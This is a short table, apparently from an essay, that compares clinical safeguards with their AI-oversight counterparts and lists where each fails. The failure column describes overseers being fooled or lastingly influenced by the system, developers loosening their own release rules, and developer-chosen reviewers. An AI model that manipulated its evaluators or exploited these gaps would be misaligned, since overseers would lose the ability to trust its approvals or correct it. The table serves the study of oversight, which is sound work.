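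The table compares the clinical safeguards with their counterparts for AI oversight, including the on/off check.

| Safeguard | What it protects in the clinic | What survives for AI | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off check | A patient whose choice depends on the stimulator's setting | Comparing exposed and unexposed evaluators on items with known answers | New evaluators can be fooled too, and the influence may outlast contact with the system |
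| Capacity assessment | The right to decide for oneself, and the safety of patients who cannot | Testing overseers on the task and retesting them after updates | A certificate misses fatigue, and some verdicts have no right answer |
| Advance directive | The earlier wishes of a patient who has lost capacity | Written release criteria that only an outside body can loosen | Developers can rewrite their own rules, and nobody declares them unfit to do so |
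| Independent review | Patients who do not notice how they have changed | Embedded evaluators who can publish without approval | The developer chooses the reviewers, who may share its models or grow used to them |
| Informed consent | The patient's choice to accept a risk to her later judgment | Telling overseers what changes to expect and asking them again later | Consent does not make approvals reliable, and the people who depend on them have not agreed |
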